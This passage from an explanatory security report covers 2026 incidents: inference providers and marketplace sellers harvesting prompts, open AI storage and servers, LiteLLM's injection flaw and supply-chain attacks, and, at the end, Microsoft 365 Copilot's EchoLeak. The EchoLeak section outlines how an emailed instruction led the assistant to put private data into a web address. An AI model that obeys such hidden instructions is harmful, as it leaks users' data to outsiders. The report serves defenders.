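The second finding was that some sellers on an open marketplace for inference turned on logging and collected whatever customers sent, without any break-in. On such a marketplace, anyone with access to a model can offer to answer requests, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that these sellers listed models very cheaply. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they opened the planted links and tried to log in to the researchers' servers by hand. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in each login attempt. The same machine was later used to test several of the planted AWS keys.

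The marketplace's pricing makes this worse. A seller who profits from the contents of prompts can charge less than one who profits only from running the model, so a system that always picks the cheapest offer will tend to favour the dishonest seller. Customers can't easily notice, because the answers may still be good.

Customers who avoided the marketplace could still have their prompts sent to its sellers. One of the keys that the seller in France tested had been sent through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. A contract requiring the gateway to name every company it forwards to would have made this a clear breach, but detecting the forwarding still required a canary.

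### A lab that opened the links

The third finding concerned a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models. Among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, although customers would expect those markings to keep it close to zero. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models triggered the same link-opening software, which means these hosts were passing data back to the lab.

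The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which Dragos identified the company as MiniMax. On 24 November MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax has disabled the system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from those logs. It said the system had recorded only links and network addresses. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

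This explanation accounts for much of the evidence. 송 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, that test links received visits 40 to 130 hours after the team sent them. Software that checks a link before the model answers would do so within seconds, so a delay this long implies that something had stored the link, as MiniMax confirmed.

Two other observations are harder to assess. Software on a different cloud service tried to copy private code repositories that the prompts mentioned, but only for prompts sent to that lab's models. Security monitoring might visit a suspicious link, but it would have less reason to copy a customer's code. Separately, someone posted the secret link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in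 Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the full link would have been enough, and MiniMax has acknowledged keeping links in its logs. The people in the chat may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint. The episode proves that people could read a stored copy of the link, but not that the rest of the prompt was stored.

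Even on the most favourable reading, the company kept part of its customers' data although they had asked for it not to be kept. Links can be sensitive too, because many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open the document. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has advised anyone who used any of three of those models on its platform to treat every secret in their requests as exposed and to revoke any keys or passwords they sent.

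Like the Chinese companies, one large US provider kept returning to a planted link. It was still visiting more than two months after the team had included the link in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has more reason to open links than a security monitor does, but few customers would expect the visits to continue for that long.

### OpenRouter's response

Three days after Moore's post, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It had also made 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, ineligible for zero data retention. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

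OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method for continuous use and checking for providers that forward requests to third parties. It will also require proof from a provider before restoring an endpoint's eligibility. These steps address a weakness in the earlier arrangement, where an endpoint's label depended largely on the provider's promises.

OpenRouter has not said which providers it removed, and they may not be the three that intruders entered. Miller, citing a post on X, says the removed providers were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala offers only private inference. Such providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, so one removal in three is more than their share of traffic would suggest, but three companies are far too few to support a conclusion about private inference.

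### How far the evidence reaches

Dragos sells security products and services, so it benefits from alarming findings. It also has not named most of the companies, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. But other companies have confirmed parts of it. MiniMax admitted opening links from marked requests, Together found planted decoys among its stolen samples, and OpenRouter removed providers after its own investigation. The evidence for the late October thefts and the marketplace sellers still comes mainly from Dragos.

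The experiment also doesn't measure how often prompts leak across the market. At the provider with the largest breach, every prompt sent during the affected windows leaked, while many other providers may have leaked none. The chance that a given prompt will leak is therefore not the roughly 0.01 per cent obtained by dividing the couple of hundred keys from that breach by two million prompts. To estimate a rate for the market, researchers would need a representative sample of services, weighted by traffic, and would have to allow for thieves who never use a canary.

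### What customers can do

Settings offer some protection, though the defaults can mislead. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only store it. To exclude those too, a developer has to change a separate data collection setting, which permits storage by default, or request only endpoints with zero data retention. Dragos advises customers to choose the inference providers themselves, check that a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoid marketplaces of resellers. It believes customers who use an outside service are least exposed when they send requests directly to the company that runs the model.

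A company can also run a model on its own machines. The cheapest complete computer Dragos lists for this costs 6,950 US dollars, but Dragos thinks that for most teams this is worth the effort only for the most sensitive work. Everyone else can limit the damage by keeping keys, passwords and private links out of prompts. They can also plant their own canaries. How many they need depends on how much of their traffic a thief is likely to copy.

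None of these measures protects data that leaks on the customer's side. The PixelLeak finding of September 2026 concerned sensitive screenshots that agents had left open to the public. An inference provider that stores nothing cannot protect an image that the customer's own agent has made public. To prevent such leaks, the customer has to restrict where the agent may save or publish files, or have a person approve each upload.

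## AI servers and storage left open to the internet

Companies often leave stored chats, model servers and gateways open to anyone on the internet, so attackers can read people's prompts without breaking into a provider or posing as an honest seller, as the thieves Dragos caught had to. A large example came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, an intermediary that gives people and businesses access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models.

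### The 302.ai bucket

A storage bucket is a folder on a cloud company's servers, where a business might keep images, backups or customer records. *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026) explains that each bucket has a permission setting. Only the owner can access a private bucket, but if the setting allows public listing, anyone who knows or guesses the address can see the name of every file, and often download the files, without a password. The owner's software usually works the same under either setting, so making a bucket public by mistake causes no errors that would alert the owner.

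Researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open 302.ai storage bucket on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) gives the same file count, while Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) reports over 18 million.

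Images, video and audio filled almost all of the space, but the most sensitive material was text. More than 144,000 files, under 1 per cent of the total, were chat logs containing prompts, answers, timestamps and the name of the model. Some users had typed in their birth dates, contact details and home addresses. Another 26,000 files were compressed archives of conversations and their attachments.

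Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll maker, which Cybernews did not name. The people who had written to the company about a purchase had probably never heard of 302.ai.

The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not confirm the cause. They found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, but that does not rule it out, because outsiders cannot normally see the owner's access logs. Those logs, if the owner kept any, are the best record of who downloaded files.

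Zukas recommends using a setting, offered by most cloud companies, that blocks public access across a whole account. The setting would have prevented this exposure, but a company that generates pictures may want some files to be public so that customers can share links to them. That company could keep its chat logs in a separate, private account.

### An old mistake with more intimate contents

Businesses were leaving cloud storage open to the internet long before chatbots became popular, and AI companies have made the same mistake. Fortune (2023) reported that a Microsoft AI team published a link to share training data, but the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of other material, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz discovered the exposure in 2023. Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data.

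WotNot, an Indian company that builds chatbots for other businesses, left a Google storage bucket open to the internet. Cybernews found it in August 2024, according to *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* (Cluley, 2024). WotNot said it had changed the bucket's access rules for a particular use and had not properly checked the result, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*. It gave its enterprise customers private systems, so the customers at risk seem to have been those who paid least.

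Zukas tried to measure the wider problem for Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections. In May 2026 he used an existing index to count 535,480 publicly listable buckets on five cloud services, holding 19.6 billion files. He looked only at file names and types, so the total includes buckets that their owners made public on purpose, and he accepts that most of the files are mundane. About 685,000 files, a tiny share, were of types that normally contain keys or passwords and rarely belong in public.

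AI products have made the contents of these stores more personal, because a complete chat history may reveal a person's fears as well as the kind of information found in a shop's order history. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes questions to models from several companies, left about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users open to outsiders. The messages reportedly included discussions of illegal activity and requests for help with suicide (Malwarebytes, *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages*, 2026).

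The app's storage, which ran on Google's Firebase platform, distinguished between strangers and signed-in users, but 404 Media reported that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. At Bondu, which makes AI toys, anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 logs of children's conversations, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Both systems checked that a visitor had an account, but not whether that account should have access to other people's chats.

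Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, reportedly fixed the error within hours of hearing about it in January 2026. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the researcher who found it then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103. That rate may not hold for app stores as a whole, because we don't know how he chose the apps, but it suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

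### Servers that answer strangers

In September 2026 Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where AI software accepts requests), according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). Of these, 2 per cent, or roughly 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a password or token before the web server passes a request on.

Researchers usually count exposed systems by scanning the internet or by searching an index of machines that others have scanned. They recognise a program by features of its replies, so the total depends on which programs they look for and how accurately they identify them.

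"Exposed" here means only that a machine replied to a stranger, not that the stranger could use a model or read any data. An endpoint with no access control at the web-server level may still have a login page inside the application, or may have no model installed. It may also be a public demonstration or a decoy run by security researchers. The scan therefore does not show that 98 per cent of AI servers are insecure, especially as it misses servers that their owners have hidden properly.

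A stronger test is to send the server a prompt. The security company Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, and 31 per cent replied without requiring a login. An earlier study by Cisco's Talos team, summarised by the networking company Tailscale, found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. About a fifth had models that strangers could use. The rest offered no model but were still open to tampering, such as uploads of untrusted models. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* gives a far higher total, but Cisco found most of its servers in ten minutes, so the difference is weak evidence of growth. Intruder, Tailscale and Mysterium all sell products that such figures might lead people to buy. The surveys are good evidence that thousands of servers are open, but not of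 what share of all AI servers that is.

An open model server, unlike an open bucket, lets a stranger cause loss without finding any secrets. Running a model takes expensive processors, and anyone who sends requests uses the owner's computing time. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (mrdecentralize) describes a criminal business that operated for about 40 days from December 2025. Its programs searched for open model servers and tested the quality of their answers, and a marketplace then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. Pillar Security, which investigated, recorded about 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy servers. The marketplace called itself a gateway, so its customers' prompts may well have passed through the criminals' own machines.

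A stranger may also be able to change what an open server does. Outsiders can delete models on an unprotected Ollama server, or create new ones and give them standing instructions, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* by insecurestack. Intruder also found more than 90 exposed installations, in government, marketing, finance and other sectors, where an attacker could have altered chatbots' workflows or answers. Owners can prevent most of this by letting the program accept connections only from the same machine, or by putting it behind a private network or a login.

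### A known flaw and a 36-hour interval

Some servers require a key, but the software that checks it is faulty. The LiteLLM gateway had such a flaw in April 2026, a few weeks after attackers published malicious releases of the software.

LiteLLM looks up the caller's key in its database for each request. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) describes how versions from 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 put the text of the key into the database query itself. The database could therefore treat part of a false key as a command, a flaw known for decades as SQL injection. Like prompt injection, it arises because data and instructions are sent together, but databases offer a dependable fix. LiteLLM's developers adopted it by passing the key separately from the query.

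The flaw mattered more than it would have in most programs because of what a gateway stores. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, lists the gateway's own virtual keys, including the master key; the customer's credentials for model providers; and configuration settings that often contain further passwords. One stored record may hold an OpenAI key with a monthly spending limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. Itai Goldman of Miggo Security, quoted by SC Media, adds prompts and answers, if the administrator has chosen to store them. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys, which might have limited the damage if an attacker copied the table, but Clark advises anyone who had a vulnerable gateway on the internet to replace every key in it.

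Clark works for the security company Sysdig, which recorded the first attack it saw on 26 April. The order of events was as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event | Time from first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 April | LiteLLM releases a corrected version | More than 5 days before |
| 20 April | LiteLLM publishes a security notice in its own code repository | 5 days 7 hours before |
| 24 April | GitHub adds the notice to its global database, which many warning tools read | 36 hours before |
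| 26 April | Sysdig records the first attempt | – |
| 8 May | The full entry appears in the public catalogue of flaws | About 12 days after |

The widely quoted 36 hours is therefore counted from the GitHub listing. Anyone following LiteLLM's notices had more than five days before the first attack Sysdig saw, and Dholakia and Jaffer stress in *Security Update* that the company released the fix before it announced the flaw. But Sysdig sees only part of the internet, so others may have attacked earlier.

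The attacker targeted the three tables that hold the most valuable secrets and ignored the lists of users and teams. Clark takes this as a sign that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public code, perhaps with a language model's help. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark does not describe the event as a confirmed break-in. One commentator in SC Media said that attackers had extracted secrets, but Sysdig's evidence does not establish this.

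Even an unsuccessful attempt shows how little time defenders may have. Suppose a team installs security updates once every 30 days and a notice can arrive on any day of that cycle. The chance that the next update comes before the first attack is then roughly

chance of patching in time ≈ days until first attack ÷ 30

For an interval of 36 hours, this is 5 per cent. Counting from LiteLLM's own notice raises it to about 18 per cent. Clark told SC Media that attackers took 23 days on average in 2025, which would give 77 per cent if every attack took that long. That average comes from a vendor and probably covers a wide range of times. Even so, a monthly schedule only makes sense if attackers are slow.

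Clark thinks AI is shortening the interval by helping attackers analyse flaws. Hanah-Marie Darley of Geordie AI told SC Media that the real change was the attack's precision, not its speed. Sysdig's records do not show whether AI helped the attacker, because a person who had read the code could have chosen the same tables. If Clark is right, more capable models could make existing weaknesses more dangerous even when the products do not change.

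Teams can patch gateways outside the monthly cycle, and LiteLLM offered a temporary settings change for those who could not upgrade immediately. Clark's more lasting advice is to keep gateways off the public internet so outsiders cannot reach the faulty check. That advice soon became relevant again, as attackers were exploiting a second LiteLLM flaw by 8 June, according to runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* (2026).

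### What counts of AI vulnerabilities include

The public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, classified 2,130 of the flaws published in 2025 as AI-related. That was 4.42 per cent of the year's entries and 34.6 per cent more than in 2024, while the catalogue as a whole grew by 17.9 per cent.

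Their definition of AI is broad. Just over half of the 6,086 AI flaws they counted from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and related hardware, including Nvidia drivers, which also run on gaming computers. Flaws in tools and applications for language models, the category closest to deployed products, rose from 419 in 2024 to 756 in 2025. Flaws in agent software rose from 74 to 263. A flaw may appear in more than one category.

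Girnus and colleagues sorted the catalogue by keyword and then had a language model check the results, but some errors remain. They report 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol, 95 of them from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must be older than the protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. They also describe nearly half of the scored flaws as high or critical severity, but only 53.5 per cent of the AI flaws had a score.

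A rise in recorded flaws does not necessarily mean that software has become less secure. The number of recorded AI flaws jumped in 2021 largely because Google had systematically audited TensorFlow, its software for building models, and such audits make products safer. The growth since 2024 covers many more products, but it also partly reflects wider use and closer scrutiny.

The catalogue also largely omits the failures that exposed 302.ai's files and many of the Ollama servers, because it lists flaws in products, and a wrong setting in one company's account normally gets no number. Yang and colleagues consider open access and leaked keys more typical of AI systems than the injection flaws that conventional scanners look for. They also found that mainstream tools often failed to recognise AI software, and they wrote more than 1,400 vulnerability rules covering over 75 components. A company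 whose scanner reports no known flaws may therefore still have a model server that anyone can use.

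## LiteLLM, March and October 2026: malicious releases of a widely used AI library

Patching a gateway quickly and keeping it off the public internet protects it from strangers, but not from a malicious update. LiteLLM's users faced this problem twice in 2026. In March, attackers used the company's publishing credentials to release two versions that stole passwords and keys from whoever installed them. In October, after LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process, an attacker took control of the new process and released a third malicious version.

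### Why thieves want LiteLLM

Besides the gateway, LiteLLM offers a library, which is code that programmers build into their own software. LiteLLM advertises that programs can use the library to call any supported model in OpenAI's format, so developers can change providers without rewriting their programs. Programmers usually get the library from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts total downloads at over 480 million. Automated systems make many of those downloads, so the number of users is far smaller. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), from the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM was present in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

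Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* notes that the library, like the gateway, often has access to several providers' keys. Thieves can use such keys to resell access to the models.

A product's supply chain is the outside software, models, data and services it is built from or depends on. LiteLLM is in the supply chain of products whose owners may never have heard of it. Dholakia and Jaffer warned that agent frameworks and tool servers can install it automatically as one of their components.

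### March: from a security scanner to a stolen password

The March attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a free scanner for known software flaws. According to Trend Micro (2026), an attacker exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's code repository in late February and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and it later conceded that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to release a malicious version of Trivy.

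LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. Krrish Dholakia, the chief executive, and Ishaan Jaffer, the technology chief, who also signs as Jaff, explained the rest at a public meeting. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The pipeline ran Trivy to check LiteLLM for flaws. As JFrog found, it installed the newest Trivy each time without checking the file, so it picked up the malicious version.
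2. Every stage of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read settings meant for other stages.
3. Those settings included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and on two registries of ready-to-run images.
4. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

LiteLLM presents this account as its understanding of events, not as proven. The account has some outside support, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with independently connecting LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack.

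In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in one of the gateway's files. In 1.82.8, they added a second file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware also ran alongside unrelated Python programs. It collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

A programming error exposed the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the code started a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, which started another process, until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. If the attackers had tested their code better, the two malicious versions might have stayed available much longer.

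### Why the Docker image escaped

Many companies run the gateway from an official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs. Dholakia and Jaffer said these customers were unaffected because LiteLLM pins the image's outside components, meaning that it specifies an exact version of each. The image did not include the malicious PyPI release, but anyone who installed LiteLLM that morning without specifying a version could have received it.

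Pinning kept the malicious package out of the image, but it would not have stopped the attackers from publishing a malicious image. The stolen settings included credentials for the image registries, so the attackers may well have been able to do this.

A pin also fails to protect if an attacker can move the version label it refers to. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it moved 76 of the 77 version labels in one repository to malicious code, so pipelines pinned to old versions received the malware anyway. A safer pin uses a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops.

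### Forty minutes or three hours, and how many victims

LiteLLM said the March versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC, which makes it 46 minutes, counting from 10:39. An alert from Britain's National Health Service gave nearly three hours, which would end at around 13:30. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00, so the alert may have counted up to the deletion or some other step after the quarantine.

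The shorter figure is the better estimate of how long the public could download the files from PyPI. LiteLLM recommended that users check their own systems for the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00. This is sensible because a company that keeps its own copy of PyPI packages may still install a file after PyPI has blocked it.

The number of victims is harder to establish. The OECD's incident monitor lists more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) traces both figures to the security company CloudSEK, which published them on 11 August after reconstructing the damage from stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. Both figures describe the same event, with an average of about 170 pipelines per organisation. Press reports named Nvidia, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group among the victims.

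The October release provides a rough check on the 434,000 pipelines reported for March. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes. At that rate, the 46 minutes in March would have produced about 22,000 downloads, roughly a twentieth of the number of pipelines. Downloads may have been faster in March, and one download can supply many pipelines, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 434,000 includes pipelines that never installed the malicious LiteLLM. Some may have belonged to victims of TeamPCP's other attacks that month, on Trivy and on tools from the security company Checkmarx, or the attackers may have found them listed in stolen files. The count of organisations could be too high for the same reasons, or too low because CloudSEK could only count victims whose data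 the attackers had left accessible.

### The reforms

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and stopped publishing until 30 March, when it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff set out several changes, some of which were still in progress at the time:

- **Isolated stages.** Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing would each run in a separate environment, so that a compromised scanner could not read publishing credentials.
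- **Short-lived credentials.** Under PyPI's Trusted Publishing, an approved job proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires, so the pipeline has no permanent password to steal. About 45,000 projects had adopted the system by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate, so LiteLLM could have used it before the attack.
- **Signed releases.** LiteLLM began to sign its Docker images, so that users could check that an image came from the company and that nobody had altered it.
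- **Pinned tools and a waiting period.** The pipeline would identify outside components by their fingerprints, and engineers would wait before adopting new versions.

A team that delays every upgrade by a week will probably avoid a malicious release that somebody detects within hours, but it will also install security fixes a week late. Such a team would still have had the April gateway flaw open when attackers tried to exploit it 36 hours after GitHub listed it. Teams can reduce this risk by delaying only routine upgrades and reviewing security fixes immediately, though an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix.

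### October: the pipeline publishes malware

The October attack started with a mistake that LiteLLM had noticed five months earlier. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues quickly spotted the error, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

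The agent system was an experiment in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The GitHub token it used for this came from the organisation owner's account and carried all the owner's powers. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the system and took the token. GitHub did not require a second factor when the attacker used the token, because the owner had already passed that check when creating it.

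The attacker then had access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker added automated jobs to internal repositories to extract more secrets, and obtained two engineers' tokens and credentials for several other internal systems, among other secrets. The attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

The attacker next targeted the repository that controls releases. They first proposed a change that would make the pipeline take its package from a malicious source, but could not get the necessary approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement and make the change.

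The attacker still needed to get the release approved. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the approval rule anyway, and believe the attacker used two engineers' identities to attract less attention in the logs.

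The malicious version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and froze the PyPI release by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20, partly because the people with access to the registry were asleep.

LiteLLM initially thought the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server that was exposed to the internet, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that some early statements were wrong and say they are now confident of the sequence of events, though outsiders cannot check most of the internal evidence.

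### Damage from version 1.107.0

This time the official Docker images carried the malware too. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the affected labels, including "latest" and "main-stable". A company that had pinned an earlier version was safe, but one that requested the latest stable image could have received the malicious one. LiteLLM's private release for enterprise customers was unaffected.

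Like the malware in version 1.82.8, the new code ran whenever Python started. Its targets included passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Encrypting the stored keys offers little protection against malware on the same machine, because administrators often keep the decryption key in settings that the malware can also read.

According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version. The usual installation tool is a Python program, so running it first would presumably have restarted the malware.

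Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Martin reports that Wiz recognised a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on a victim's account and the victim gets the bill. As of 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remained unidentified.

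### Why the reforms did not stop it

In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledges that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. Most of the March reforms were designed for an attacker who was outside the pipeline or controlled only one of its components. Dholakia and Jaff had wanted users to be able to detect a release published with stolen credentials, a tampered file in a registry, or a version label moved after publication. In October the attacker could issue commands to the pipeline, so the controls helped the attacker.

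| Reform after March | What it can prevent | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated stages | A compromised scanner stealing publishing credentials | The attacker controlled the release process itself |
| Short-lived credentials | Later use of a stolen publishing password | The attacker ran a job that had permission to publish |
| Signed images | Someone passing off another image as LiteLLM's | LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious image |
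| Pinned build tools | A malicious new version of a tool entering the pipeline | The attacker changed the source of the package |

Earlier measures would have helped most. Cancelling the master key in May would have closed this route. The company could also have followed the rule of least privilege and limited the AI agent's token to proposing changes to a few repositories, which would have given the attacker far less access even with the key still active. The danger came from the permissions the company had given the agent system, and a less capable model in that system would have held the same token.

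Aqua knew about its stolen token before March, and LiteLLM knew about its exposed key before October. Each company responded but did not replace all of its compromised credentials, which contributed to the attacks. Deleting a leaked file is only part of the repair, because anyone who copied the key beforehand can keep using it.

### What a signature proves

To sign an image, the publisher calculates a fingerprint of its contents and uses a private key to produce a signature for that fingerprint. A user checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the image has not changed since it was signed and that the signer could use the private key. It does not show that the code is safe or that an employee started the release.

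LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November. In keyless signing, the release job proves its identity to an outside service and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows how users can check the 4 December release to confirm that the image came from the exact job and repository expected. This is an improvement, because an image built anywhere else would fail the check. But the October attacker used LiteLLM's own release repository, so the malicious image would presumably have passed.

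Comparing the package with its source code would have been a better test. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) records that the October package contained three files that were absent from the public source code for version 1.107.0. LiteLLM had made this comparison after March, when it checked older releases for tampering. An automatic comparison before each release could have revealed the extra files, provided that nobody could use the owner's GitHub token to switch it off. An attacker with that token could also have put the malware in the source code, but people reading the code would then have had a chance to notice it.

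LiteLLM has since opened a private registry, where it will release fixes for its most severe flaws before making them public. It argues that a public fix shows attackers how a flaw works. The April attack on the gateway makes this plausible, but users outside the registry will have to wait longer for those fixes. The security company Trail of Bits has also reviewed LiteLLM's code in a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM is releasing the resulting fixes over several weeks.

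### The same route into AI developers

The companies that train leading models also depend on outside software. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had planted malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the library that the French AI developer Mistral provides for connecting to its models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through that library.

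Also in May, a supply-chain attack compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. Even a few compromised devices can be dangerous, depending largely on which credentials they hold and what those credentials allow. LiteLLM's attacker needed only one owner's token to reach every repository.

In October the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral's researchers said their AI agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules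 of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The two sides therefore agree that an intrusion took place but disagree about how serious and how legitimate it was. Both have an interest in the answer, since Cathedral gains attention from a dramatic break-in and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Unlike the LiteLLM attacks, this one depended on AI agents, according to Cathedral. More capable agents might find such weaknesses faster, although the one used here was in ordinary business software.

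Models can also carry weaknesses from one product to another. Developers often download a published model and build on it, as they would a library, and files in some model formats can run code as soon as a program loads them. In October 2026 researchers reported 16,977 vulnerable models that developers had reused in more than 5,000 code repositories. A vulnerable model is not necessarily malicious, and many repositories hold experiments that nobody runs, so we cannot tell from these figures how many products are in danger. But reuse is common enough for one flawed model to affect many projects. Pinning alone would not solve this problem, because it keeps a vulnerable model in place until somebody replaces it.

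## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft through hidden instructions

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider take a company's private data by sending an employee an email. The attack worked through the language model, whereas the thieves who targeted LiteLLM and the inference providers mostly used stolen keys and ordinary software flaws. The security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025.

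### One email and one ordinary question

Copilot could read the mail and files that the employee could open. An outsider could not sign in or ask Copilot anything, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot used incoming mail as material for its answers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe a chain that runs, in outline, as follows:

1. The outsider sends an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions meant for the assistant.
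2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts private details into a web address in its answer.
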